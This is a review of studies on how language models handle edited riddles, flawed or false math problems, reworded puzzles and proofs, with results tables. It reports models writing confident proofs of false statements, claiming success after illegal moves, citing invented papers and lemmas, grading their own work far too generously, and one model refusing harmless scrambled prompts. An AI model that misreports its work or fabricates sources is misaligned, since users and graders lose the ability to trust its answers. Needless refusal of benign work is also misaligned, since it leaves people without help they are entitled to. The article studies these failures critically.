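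The researchers asked nine models each of the 60 questions ten times, requesting one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. They also recruited 100 adults, who each answered three original riddles and three edited ones on paper. For each response, graders recorded whether it was correct and whether it relied on a trick or took the question literally. A language model graded the models' responses, and its grades agreed closely with those of a person who checked 240 of them.

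The models answered 84.9% of the original riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the edited ones. People did better on the edited versions, answering 80.5% correctly, compared with 50.5% of the originals. As expected from the method, 90.8% of the models' errors on the edited riddles came from using a needless trick. People's errors were more mixed, and 57.6% of their errors on the original riddles came from reading the question too literally.

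The grading was generous. In one edited riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Monday. The graders accepted the original riddle's trick answer, that his horse was named Sunday, because it is consistent with the edited story. A needless trick therefore counted as an error only when it failed to solve the problem.

To see whether memory contributed, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve the edited twin. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 on the original and by 0.76 on its twin. That would reduce a 50% chance of solving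 the twin to about 43%.

This is a fairly modest correlation, but general ability can't easily explain it. A stronger model would probably do better on both versions, while recalling the old answer would help with one and hurt with the other, as happened here.

Still, a model can remember a riddle without misapplying its answer. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 97.7% on the original riddles to 34.6% on the edited ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro had reproduced just as many riddles, but its score fell only from 96% to 86%. The study doesn't explain why Gemini did so much better on the edited riddles.

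The study's main limitation is that none of the nine models ran in reasoning mode, so its percentages can't be assumed to hold for reasoning models. The researchers also asked for a one-sentence explanation, which left the models little room to check their first answer. Reasoning might have corrected many of these errors, although Jang and colleagues' results suggest that it could also have added some.

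The comparison with people also has a weakness. The researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew the riddle, so the people mostly had no memorised answer to mislead them. People who knew all 30 riddles by heart might make the same mistakes as the models more often. Researchers could test this by teaching participants the original riddles first.

The two general objections are weaker here. The edited riddles were much easier for people, so it is hard to argue that the edits made them more difficult. As for misprints, "How is this possible?" is an odd question to ask about an ordinary event, and it does hint at a trick, but people who read the same question usually answered it literally.

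Fascendini and colleagues discuss the further objection that looking for a trick is statistically rational if nearly every question of this form has one. They reply that, whatever we call it, the model has failed to evaluate whether this question needs a trick. Both points can be true, because a habit that usually works can still fail in an unusual case.

### Impossible problems and false theorems

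Some edits leave a problem with no valid answer, so the right response is to point out the flaw. In *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) created 1,129 such problems from standard mathematics tests. In one original, Zaid earns $6,000, spends two thirds of it on rent, donates a quarter of the rest and gives his daughter $700, which leaves $800. In the edited version, he donates three quarters of the rest, so he has only $500 left and can't give her $700.

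Other edits removed necessary information, misused units, or added false assumptions or contradictory conditions. A response earned full credit for identifying and explaining the flaw, and half credit for doing so vaguely or partially. The 19 models mostly date from 2024 and early 2025. GPT-4o averaged 0.61 out of 1, DeepSeek-R1 0.82 and Grok-3-Reasoning 0.89. Models specialised in mathematics did badly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 89% of the original problems but scored 0.27 on the flawed ones.

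A model might miss a flaw because it can't do the underlying mathematics, so Ma and colleagues recalculated the scores using only flawed problems whose originals the model had solved. GPT-4o's score rose only from 0.61 to 0.62. Instructing Qwen2.5-7B to solve the problems "with criticism" raised its score from 0.44 to 0.67, while its accuracy on the originals fell by only about one percentage point. The model could evidently recognise many of the flaws but didn't check for them without the instruction.

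Some of the flaws are debatable. For example, Zaid could borrow $200, so −$200 is a fair description of his finances. But reasoning models generally did better than other models on this test, so they are not always worse at handling edited problems. Some responses still repeated the same reasoning for thousands of tokens. Reasoning models may have done better because suspicion of the question helped here. In Jang and colleagues' test, the unusual conditions were valid, so the same suspicion led models away from the correct answer.

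Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026), in *BrokenMath*, asked models to prove false theorems. They started with problems from 2025 competitions, had GPT-5-mini edit them, and had a medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad check the results. One original fixes a positive integer c and asks for every integer-valued function f, defined on the integers from 10¹⁰⁰ upwards, that satisfies

f(xy + c) = f(x) + f(y).

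Only the function that is zero everywhere works. The edited version asks the solver to show that a nonzero function exists.

GPT-5 wrote supposed proofs of 28.5% of the 501 false statements, the lowest rate among the 11 models. The rate was 33.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, and 70.1% for DeepSeek-V3.1. GPT-5's rate was much higher on problems that were hard for it. Among problems that required a proof, it was 47.2% when GPT-5 had failed to solve the original and 20.8% when it had succeeded. Even the lower rate is worrying, because GPT-5 could prove the true versions of those statements.

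Petrov and colleagues call this sycophancy, meaning that the model goes along with the user's mistaken belief. They also asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, to prove the opposite of each false statement, and it tried to do so in 97.7% of cases. This shows that the model usually attempted whatever the user asked for, not that it could distinguish the true statement from the false one. In competitions, "show that" almost always comes before a true statement, so the phrase may be a cue to produce a proof rather than to doubt the claim.

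Every proof of a false theorem contains an invalid step. *BrokenMath* doesn't record whether that step was a substitution or a reasoning failure, so its rates are an upper limit on how often substitution led to a false proof in this test. Telling DeepSeek-V3.1 to check the statement first cut its rate from 70% to about 36%.

### Scores from late 2026

The best current models are much less likely to claim a proof of a false statement. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) run a regularly updated test called BrokenArXiv, which asks models to prove false claims from research mathematics. Since August 2026, the claims have come from conjectures and predictions that recent papers refuted. One concerns finite groups, which are finite sets with an operation similar to multiplication. The claim is that in some group with an odd number of elements, two randomly chosen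 elements give the same product in either order with probability exactly 1/17, but no such group exists.

A response earns 3 points if it states that the claim is false, 2 if it admits that it has no complete proof or has changed the claim, 1 if it proves a different claim without saying so, and 0 if it claims to prove the false one. A model that always answered "I can't prove this" would therefore score 66.7%. The table compares the results from October 2026 with accuracy on research questions that have a definite final answer.

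| Model | Final-answer questions | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4% | 80.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.8% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 83.0% | 39.8% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45.7% | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 38.3% | 49.7% |

When the test began in March 2026, models regularly claimed to have proved false statements. On the harder August version, GPT-6 Astra never did so in its 168 responses. It identified the statement as false in 77 of them and said that it couldn't prove the statement in the other 91. GPT-6.1 Sol also never claimed to have proved a false statement on that version.

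Strong mathematical ability doesn't guarantee this kind of caution. Gemini 4 Argon did better than Opus 5.5 on the final-answer questions but averaged 39.8% here, well below what a model would score by always admitting failure. For the average to be that low, at least 40% of its responses must have earned 0 or 1 point. Responses that earn 1 point sometimes add an assumption or reinterpret a term and call the change "standard" instead of arguing that it is allowed.

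GPT-5's 28.5% and the zero in these results come from different tasks. In BrokenArXiv, models are asked to "try to prove" a claim, which makes it easier to admit failure, and they can run code that might reveal a counterexample. But the claims come from research rather than school competitions, and Petrov and colleagues found that harder problems led to more false proofs, so the improvement is probably real. Because BrokenArXiv doesn't pair each false claim with a matching true one, we can't tell from it whether a false proof came from a familiar method or from some other mistake.

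The closest recent evidence on everyday trick questions comes from SimpleBench, a set of over 200 questions about space, time and social situations. Claude Fable, a 2026 model, ranks first on the test's undated leaderboard with 81.9%, below the 83.7% average of nine people. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page, those people answered only some of the questions, and the test's creators intended the questions to be hard for models but relatively easy for people. The gap of under two points is small for a test designed that way, and with only nine people it could easily be chance.

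## Experiments that reword a problem or make it longer

If a model solves a set of problems but often fails edited versions with the same answers, the wording must affect its success. But these failures are only weak evidence about why the model fails.

In *MATH-Perturb* and *The Riddle Riddle*, one particular wrong answer suggested that the model had used the original problem's method. A wrong answer to a reworded problem seldom shows this, because the model may have misread the new text, made an arithmetic mistake or run out of space. Wrong answers to lengthened problems are also hard to interpret, because each extra step is another chance to make a mistake.

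### New names, new numbers and extra clauses

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) took 100 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K, a popular test set, and turned them into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the same 100-question test, then ran 25 models on all of them.

GSM-Symbolic also tests models on longer versions of grade-school math problems. One problem asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The longest version adds a third rate after 25 minutes and a discount on bills over $10. Another variant adds an irrelevant clause. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190,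 but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 81% | 38% | 18% |
| Gemma2-9B | 87% | 79% | 42% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 95% | 88% | 63% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 93% | 94% | 77% |

Chance could partly explain the falls in the second column. Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated each model's score on the original questions as exact, and Ivanova and colleagues objected that 100 questions are only a sample. A model with a true accuracy of 81% would score 85 or more out of 100 roughly one time in six, so Phi-3-mini's result is weak evidence of a fall. In a revised version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not statistically significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions. They reply that a solver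 who truly understood a question would get it right whatever names it used, so the variation is itself a finding. That is a fair point about an ideal solver, but it doesn't show that average accuracy fell.

Some of the new numbers were also larger, which makes arithmetic errors more likely. The researchers checked the calculations in Gemma2-9B's answers and found that 98.9% were right on the original problems and 98.3% on the new versions. If a typical problem needs four calculations, that difference would lower the model's score by about two percentage points, but the score fell by eight. Arithmetic errors therefore seem to explain only a small part of the drop.

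The irrelevant clause lowered scores much more, by over 65 points for Phi-3-mini. It is also the only edit here that can produce a wrong answer that suggests how the model reached it. In school problems, "but five of them" is usually a cue to subtract, and a solver who follows that cue gets 185. Showing a model eight worked examples of the same problem without the clause made little difference in most cases, although a few models improved a lot.

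However, some of these items have debatable answers. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer ignores the donation, but a reader could sensibly assume the writer mentioned it for a reason.

*GSM-Symbolic* hypothesised that current models could not do genuine logical reasoning and instead tried to copy the reasoning steps in their training data. Its results don't support such a general claim. GPT-4o did just as well with new names and numbers, and o1-preview still did well when problems had two extra clauses. A model that subtracts the small kiwis makes a bad mistake, probably in response to a cue, but it may still reason correctly about the other problems.

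### Scrambled text

The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* avoids the arithmetic problem by leaving the numbers unchanged. It applies 14 transformations to problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Some reverse the order of the words, write the text in a zigzag across a grid or alternate its words with those of a second problem. Others insert "not not" before adjectives and numbers. A short program can undo each transformation, and the prompt explains the rule. Once a model restores the text, the calculations, logic and answer are the same as in the original.

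Accuracy fell by an average of 7% for GPT-5.4, 10% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 42% for Claude Opus 4.6, 47% for Qwen3-30B and 55% for Nemotron-7B. Claude's figure is misleading as a measure of its reasoning. The model refused to process most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols, possibly because its safety filters wrongly flagged scrambled text as an attack.

For the other models, much of the difficulty seems to be reading the text. In one transformation, the text runs along the rows of a grid, left to right and then right to left. Gemini solved 98% of these problems and Qwen3 solved 16%. When the same text ran down and up the columns instead, Gemini solved 65% and Qwen3 about 1%, although the mathematics was identical. A model receives a grid row by row, so letters that are neighbours in a column arrive far apart.

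The researchers' limit of 32,000 tokens per response may also have affected the results. When the text ran around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron-7B averaged 27,000 tokens per response and solved none of the problems, so the limit may have cut off many of its attempts.

In a second experiment, which involved no decoding, the researchers put several ordinary AIME problems in one prompt and graded only the last. Claude Opus 4.6 and all the open models they tested did worse on a problem when it came after others, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro held up well. The paper attributes the decline to a basic limit of the attention mechanism, which relates each token to earlier ones. That may be right for some models, but a model could also be spending less effort on each problem when it has several to solve.

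Neither experiment measures whether models substitute familiar technical phrases for reasoning. The prompt for the scrambled problems already included an instruction to restore the text before solving the problem, so researchers could grade the two steps separately. If a model restored a problem correctly but solved it incorrectly, the error would at least be in the mathematics.

### Simpler sentences

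Rewording a problem can also help a model solve it. In *Syntactic Blind Spots*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) gave four sets of school arithmetic problems to five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each question that a model got wrong, they found one with similar grammar that it had got right. They then used another language model to rewrite the failed question in the form of the correctly answered one, without changing its meaning.

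When given the rewritten versions, Qwen correctly answered 57 GSM8K questions it had failed, which raised its accuracy from 84.5% to 88.9%. Gemma correctly answered 109, which raised its accuracy from 37.8% to 46.0%. The five models each solved between about 13% and 32% of the questions they had failed. In these cases the model could evidently do the arithmetic once the sentences were simpler.

Williamson and colleagues infer that unfamiliar grammar leads models to apply the wrong familiar strategy. This would fit the earlier finding that models can tie sentence patterns to subjects, but the researchers graded only final answers, so they can't distinguish a wrong strategy from a misreading. They also rewrote only the questions that models had failed. Any rewording might change the results on some borderline questions in either direction, but this design could detect only changes from wrong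 to right. Also rewriting the questions that models had answered correctly would give a fairer estimate of the effect.

The rewriting model might also have solved part of a problem while rewording it, for example by stating a relationship that the original only implied. One annotator checked ten pairs by hand and found that the rewording kept the meaning in all ten, but that is a small sample.

The study also found that the GSM8K questions each of the five models failed had higher grammatical complexity scores. This result is harder to interpret because the score includes a count of the nouns, names, numbers and verbs in the question, so longer questions score higher. Longer questions also tend to contain more facts and need more steps, so they may be harder for reasons unrelated to grammar.

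### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, another Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), set off a public argument about whether reasoning models reason. It used four puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg as a stopping place and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move *n* discs, the solver moves the top *n* − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the other *n* − 1 on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* discs take 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five discs, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

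In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping coloured checkers along a line and rearranging stacks of blocks.

Shojaee and colleagues tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and checked every move with a simulator. On each puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size, around eight discs for the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point the models also began to write shorter reasoning traces, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed reasoning that generalises beyond a certain complexity.

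The best-known reply is Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a comment written largely by the language model Claude Opus. It makes three main objections.

One objection is that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a three-seat boat, yet the original experiment included such cases and counted them as failures. This objection is correct, and Shojaee and colleagues later limited the puzzle to five pairs. They point out that models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and that the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve.

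Another objection is that solutions for the largest towers were too long to write out. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for roughly 12 discs. But eight discs need only about 2,550 tokens for the final list of moves. An earlier version of the comment put the limit at six or seven discs because it assumed that models would write out the full list at every step. Lawsen suggests that models stop early to keep their answers short, and quotes one output: "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". That may explain some incomplete lists, but not the illegal moves, the first of which typically came at around move 40 with eight discs.

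The third objection is that models do know how to solve the puzzle. In a small, informal test, Lawsen asked models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, and several wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues respond that the program is so well known that a model could have copied it from its training data. Both could be right. Recalling a standard program is fair when it fits the problem, but it shows little about how a model would handle an unfamiliar puzzle.

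Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, similarly argue that artefacts of the experiment confound its conclusion.

A sudden collapse is also weaker evidence than it looks. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete the 255 moves for eight discs about 77% of the time, but using the same method it would complete the 4,095 moves for twelve discs less than 2% of the time.

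The results don't quite fit a constant error rate, however. A model that typically made its first mistake around move 40 would have an error rate of about 1 in 40. At that rate it would complete the five-disc puzzle less than half the time, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. Errors seem to become more frequent as the puzzle grows, and none of the objections explains why. DeepSeek-R1 still failed at eight discs when the researchers removed the randomness from its choice of tokens, so that randomness is not the main reason.

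The paper therefore found a weakness in carrying out long procedures, but wrongly presented it as a general limit on reasoning. It also provides little evidence that models substitute familiar phrases for reasoning, because a model that follows the right method but moves the wrong disc at move 40 has still made a real attempt at the problem.

### Later tests of the puzzles

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether models fail at long puzzles because the answers are too long. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, continuing from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently with about eight or more discs, so the length of the answer can't be the whole explanation. But splitting the task may create its own difficulty, because the model has to work out from each new position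 where it is in the plan. Two copies of the model taking turns did even worse, often making legal moves back and forth without making progress.

River Crossing gave the opposite result. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable cases, Gemini reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a four-seat boat. That takes 197 crossings if two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back each time, until everyone is over. The hardest case was five pairs with a three-seat boat, which takes far fewer crossings but has very few valid solutions. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty.

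A response printed in *BeyondBench* (2025) comes closer to substitution. Qwen3-4B, a small model without a long reasoning trace, attempted the seven-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 127 moves. Its first 22 moves were correct, but move 23 put disc 5 on top of the smaller disc 3. More illegal moves followed, and line 63 of the response states that all the discs had reached the target peg. The illegal move is a reasoning failure, but the claim of success looks more like substitution, since solutions usually end that way and the moves didn't support it.

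*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) helps to explain why models can write a correct program but fail to list the moves. On a different task, the researchers let two reasoning models run a program, then told them they could no longer run it but left the program and its output in view. At a depth of 31, neither model scored above 0.4%, so having a correct method in view was not enough for them to carry it out by hand. When they could run code, the larger model often needed only one run at a depth of 127.

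Newer models still struggle with long puzzles. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle. They report that accuracy often fell by more than 50% once puzzles passed a certain size. They argue that genuine reasoning should decline gradually, so an abrupt fall suggests pattern matching. But a small, constant error rate can also produce an abrupt fall, as in the 99.9% example above, which uses a formula from their paper.

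In the checkers puzzle, a piece may jump only over a piece of the other colour, but the automatic grader also accepts jumps over a piece of the same colour. This error would make scores too high, so it can't explain the collapse.

### Other explanations and how to rule them out

The amount of reasoning a model does can also distort comparisons like these. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 solved 0.3% of logic puzzles without extended thinking and 27.3% with it. Readers comparing models run at different settings could easily mistake such a gap for a difference in ability.

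The other is that a model may remember the original problems from training. Its score on them is then too high, and even a harmless rewording will appear to hurt its performance. Shojaee and colleagues found a possible sign of this in the AIME. People did better on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones, but models did worse, perhaps because the 2024 problems were more common in their training data.

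The table lists a control for each of the main alternatives to substitution.

| Possible cause of the lower score | Control |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic slips | Keep the same numbers, or check each calculation separately from the method |
| Length limits | Use problems whose full solutions fit easily within the limit, and count cut-off answers separately |
| Faulty items or grading | Solve every item before the test, and try the grader on answers known to be right or wrong |
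| Effort of decoding altered text | Ask for the restored text first, and compare only the problems that the model restored correctly |
| Too little reasoning effort | Run both versions at the same setting, then repeat at a higher one |
| Memorised originals | Start from new problems that the model can't have seen, and reword those |
| Refusals | Report them separately from wrong answers |

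## What experts found in proofs written by models

A final answer seldom shows how a model reached it, but in a written proof an expert can look for the first step that fails. Mathematicians who read models' proofs in 2025 and 2026 found steps labelled "trivial" that were not, known theorems used where their conditions fail, and citations of results that do not exist. They also found attempts at reasoning that went wrong and some correct proofs. These readings are good evidence of what it looks like when familiar phrases replace reasoning in a proof, but weaker evidence of how often this happens, because the graders mostly recorded whether a proof was correct or used error categories that don't separate such phrases from failed reasoning.

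### Competition proofs

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) gives high-school students six problems that each require a full proof. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave the 2025 problems to 11 reasoning models, starting within hours of the problems' release. Each model tried every problem four times. Graders with olympiad experience marked each solution out of 7, so a perfect total was 42.

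Seven of the models averaged 2 points or less, which is under 5%. The best four were a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 (12.6 points), Gemini 2.5 Pro (10.3), o3 (9.1) and o4-mini (8.0). Of these four, only Gemini was available before the problems became public, so the other three might have seen solutions in training.

The graders classified the first mistake in each failed solution as an error of logic, assumption, creativity or calculation. "Creativity" meant a strategy that could never have worked. Logic errors were the most common, but this category covers both substitution and reasoning failure. In one solution, Claude 3.7 Sonnet proved a claim for one value of an index and then used it for every value, which is a reasoning failure. o3-mini often called an essential step "trivial" and moved on, although the models had been instructed in the prompt not to skip important steps. This is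 closer to substitution.

The models almost always claimed to have solved the olympiad problem, even when they had failed, whereas people who fail usually know it. The notable exceptions were two attempts in which o3 conceded that it could not give a rigorous solution.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's proofs also cited invented sources, especially on problems the model had trouble solving. In one problem, cupcakes stand in a circle and each of *n* people gives every cupcake a score. Each person can cut the circle into *n* runs of neighbouring cupcakes so that, by their own scores, every run totals at least 1. The task is to prove that the cupcakes can be shared out so that everyone gets a total of at least 1 by their own scores. Gemini's solution relied on a "Fair Partition Lemma", presented as a known result and attributed to a paper with an emoji in its title. Petrov and colleagues could not find the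 paper.

The lemma is nearly the problem itself, except that the groups no longer have to be runs of neighbours. Without that condition, the statement is false for some sets of scores when there are three or more people, as was already known in the theory of fair division. The words "known result" therefore hid a gap that no proof could fill, because Gemini had dropped the condition that makes the problem solvable.

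Another solution shows a habit that probably comes from training. The problem was to find all positive integers *k* that make a certain expression a whole number. The model QwQ worked out that the answer is every even number, then wrote that the problem required a boxed answer and boxed the number 2. The problem didn't require a boxed answer, but developers often tell models to box final answers so that a program can find and reward them.

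Models were also poor at detecting these faults. When o3-mini graded the solutions with access to a marking scheme and a correct solution, it gave its own work an average of 19.5 points out of 42, compared with 0.9 from the human graders.

Scores on competition proofs soon rose. Later in 2025, *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues) reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly proved almost 83% of a set of problems from the Putnam, a difficult contest for undergraduates. Those problems had been public for some time, so the model may have seen some of them. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang, also in 2025, described Gemini 2.5 Pro as capable of winning gold at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The USAMO scores are therefore out of date, and the graders' notes on how the proofs failed are now more useful than the scores.

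### "Trivial" steps and vague arguments

The Open Proof Corpus contains 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for 1,010 problems, nearly all from competitions. Thirteen judges, all with olympiad experience, marked 43% of the proofs as correct. Two judges independently read about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of those, which suggests that each judge was wrong about 5% of the time.

The judges had to reject a proof that called a step trivial unless it was immediately obvious why. They also had to reject proofs that left out long calculations or relied on a theorem too obscure to find with a quick search. The prompt had told the models to explain every step and to admit when they were unsure, so if a model still called a difficult step trivial, the judges were to assume that it did not know how to derive it.

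This is a sensible way to grade, but the assumption is untested because nobody later asked the models to fill in the "trivial" steps. The judges also labeled each proof only as correct or incorrect, which doesn't show how many failed because of the rule.

Only 114 of the more than 1,700 incorrect proofs in the corpus included a statement that the model could not solve the problem. o3 wrote 109 of those, and all the other models together wrote five. Even o3 was more likely to write an incorrect proof than to state that it could not solve the problem.

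The best example of substitution in the corpus comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which cited problem G8 from the 2004 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist in more than 15 solutions. G8 is a geometry problem, but many of these solutions had nothing to do with geometry. In one problem, contestants in a queue pay a euro each time they move forward, and the solver must find the most money that the jury can collect. Gemini derived an equation, wrote that it was an identity and did not help, and then wrote that it would use the argument from the solution to G8. According to Dekoninck and colleagues, the citation consistently appeared where the model seemed to get stuck. Because the same citation appears in unrelated problems, always where the derivation stalls, it is very unlikely to depend on the conditions of any of them.

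The judges also tested how often a correct answer comes with a valid proof. They took recent problems with a definite final answer and read only the solutions that had reached the correct one. When they also required a valid proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 8% of its score and o3 lost almost 30%, although the two had similar scores for final answers.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, sorted the errors more finely. They gave ten reasoning models 200 problems, ranging from middle school to university, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro check each proof for ten types of error. Two of the types are close to substitution:

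- A "vague argument" relies on intuition, a diagram or the word "obvious" instead of a justification. The example is "The series obviously converges because the terms get smaller". The terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … get smaller too, but that sum grows without limit.
- A "hidden assumption" applies a theorem or operation without establishing its hypotheses, such as differentiating a function that is only known to be continuous. The answer "yes, by the extreme value theorem" would count as one.

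Vague arguments and hidden assumptions were among the four most common types of error across all the models. The other two were steps that break a rule of logic or algebra, and proofs with an essential part missing. As the problems got harder, vague arguments made up a larger share of the errors and hidden assumptions a slightly smaller one.

These counts depend heavily on the judge. Gemini accepted 32.5% of o3's proofs, while two other models judging the same proofs accepted 46.5% and 63.5%. People checked 240 of Gemini's verdicts and mostly agreed with them, with a correlation of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement). But they checked only whether each proof was correct, not which type of error it contained.

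Gemini was sometimes too strict as well. One problem asked for a proof that a number is divisible by 11 exactly when the alternating sum of its digits is. A model argued that 10 has the same remainder as −1 when divided by 11, so each power of 10 has the same remainder as the matching power of −1. Gemini marked the proof incomplete because the problem did not list the rule about powers. Most mathematicians would accept that step without comment, and Guo and colleagues agree that the verdict was wrong.

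Guo and colleagues told three models to justify every step rigorously, not to rely on the word "obvious", and to prove any advanced theorem they used. If the models had called steps obvious only to save space, these instructions should have helped. One model's accuracy rose from 24.5% to 28%, another's stayed at about 21%, and the third's fell from 37% to 32.5%. With 200 problems, changes of this size could be due to chance. The results show no sign that the models had been leaving out many valid arguments, though having to prove every advanced theorem also gave them more chances to make mistakes.

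### False statements treated as known results

Competition problems have short solutions that use school or undergraduate mathematics. Research questions depend on specialised theorems, so a model can cite many more theorems by name, and fewer readers can tell whether they apply. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) assembled ten questions from their own research that they had already solved, usually in five pages or less, but whose solutions they had not published. On 4 and 5 February 2026, they gave the questions to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, without follow-up hints. Each question's author then commented on the best solutions and some of the others.

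Question 1, from Martin Hairer, is about a random field, which is a random quantity spread over three-dimensional space. The "phi-four measure" gives the probabilities for such a field in a simple model of interacting particles, and the "free field measure" gives them when there is no interaction. Two measures are equivalent if exactly the same events have probability zero under both. For example, the measures for endless tosses of a fair coin and of a slightly biased coin are not equivalent, because the event that half of the tosses are heads in the long run has probability 1 for the fair coin and 0 for the biased one. Hairer asks whether adding a fixed smooth function to the field gives a measure equivalent to the original phi-four measure.

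In some attempts, the model's argument went like this:

1. The phi-four measure is equivalent to the free field measure.
2. Adding a smooth function to the free field gives an equivalent measure.
3. Therefore, adding a smooth function to the phi-four field also gives an equivalent measure.

The first statement is true in two dimensions but false in three. The second is true, and the third follows from the first two, but this conclusion is also false in three dimensions. Hairer proves that some event has probability 1 before the function is added and 0 afterwards.

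This error is like applying the extreme value theorem on an open interval, except that the overlooked condition is the number of dimensions rather than whether the interval includes its endpoints. The model used a familiar statement instead of making the check that the question called for, and its reasoning after that was sound. Another possibility is that the model had learned the fact wrongly, because nobody reports asking it separately whether the two measures are equivalent in three dimensions.

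In another attempt, ChatGPT cited a note on Hairer's website as a detailed proof, but the note contained only a very short sketch. Hairer remarks that mathematicians do not accept a result on the basis of such a sketch, and the prompt required the standards of the published literature.

In Question 2, Paul Nelson asks whether a single function W works for every member of an infinite family of mathematical objects. W works if, for each member, we can find a function V that makes an integral combining W and V finite and never zero. In its best attempt, ChatGPT chose a suitable W and correctly reduced the problem to showing that a simpler integral is not zero. The key step was to show this, because contributions to the integral can cancel each other.

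ChatGPT tried to avoid the difficulty by choosing V so that all the contributions were equal and could not cancel. Justifying this choice required the proof's main idea, but ChatGPT only cited a "standard Howe-vector existence result", which supposedly provides a V that is zero outside a small set of matrices. According to Nelson, the condition in that result never holds. Multiplying a matrix by a nonzero number changes the value of V only by a nonzero factor, so if V is nonzero at a matrix, it is also nonzero at every rescaled copy of that matrix.

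Question 7, from Shmuel Weinberger, asks whether groups of a certain kind can describe the loops in a particular type of space. The models' proofs relied on a false theorem linking a map's fixed points, which are the points it doesn't move, to a quantity called the Lefschetz number. Weinberger gave a simple counterexample, in which the whole number line is shifted by some distance. Every point moves, so the theorem would require the Lefschetz number to be 0, but as the models had defined it, the number is −1. The classical Lefschetz theorem concerns compact spaces, such as a closed, bounded interval, and the number line is not compact.

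Weinberger also explains why these proofs could not be repaired. They used only two properties of the space, and an earlier construction by the mathematician Fowler has both properties but does not satisfy the conclusion. The conclusion therefore cannot be proved from those properties alone.

In Question 5, Andrew Blumberg asks for a definition and a theorem in algebraic topology, which uses algebra to study shapes. The best answers gave essentially correct versions of both. Like the human proof, their proofs followed the outline of an earlier paper, but some details were sketchy or slightly garbled. Other attempts were much worse. Several cited nonexistent lemmas from a well-known paper by Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel, and one invented a paper and credited the result to it.

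### Easier questions and missing endings

Some models answered a different question from the one asked. Question 3, from Lauren Williams, is about Markov chains, processes that jump at random between states. In the long run, a typical chain spends a fixed share of its time in each state. The question gives a formula for these shares, built from special polynomials, and asks for a chain that produces them. The rule for the jumps must not be described using those polynomials.

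The best attempt used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method that works for any target. In its simplest form, the algorithm proposes a jump from state *a* to state *b* and accepts it with probability equal to the target share of *b* divided by that of *a*, or with certainty if the ratio is more than 1. The jumps therefore depend on the formula that the question had excluded. The algorithm's hypotheses hold and it produces the right shares, so a reader would find the failure only by comparing the solution with the question.

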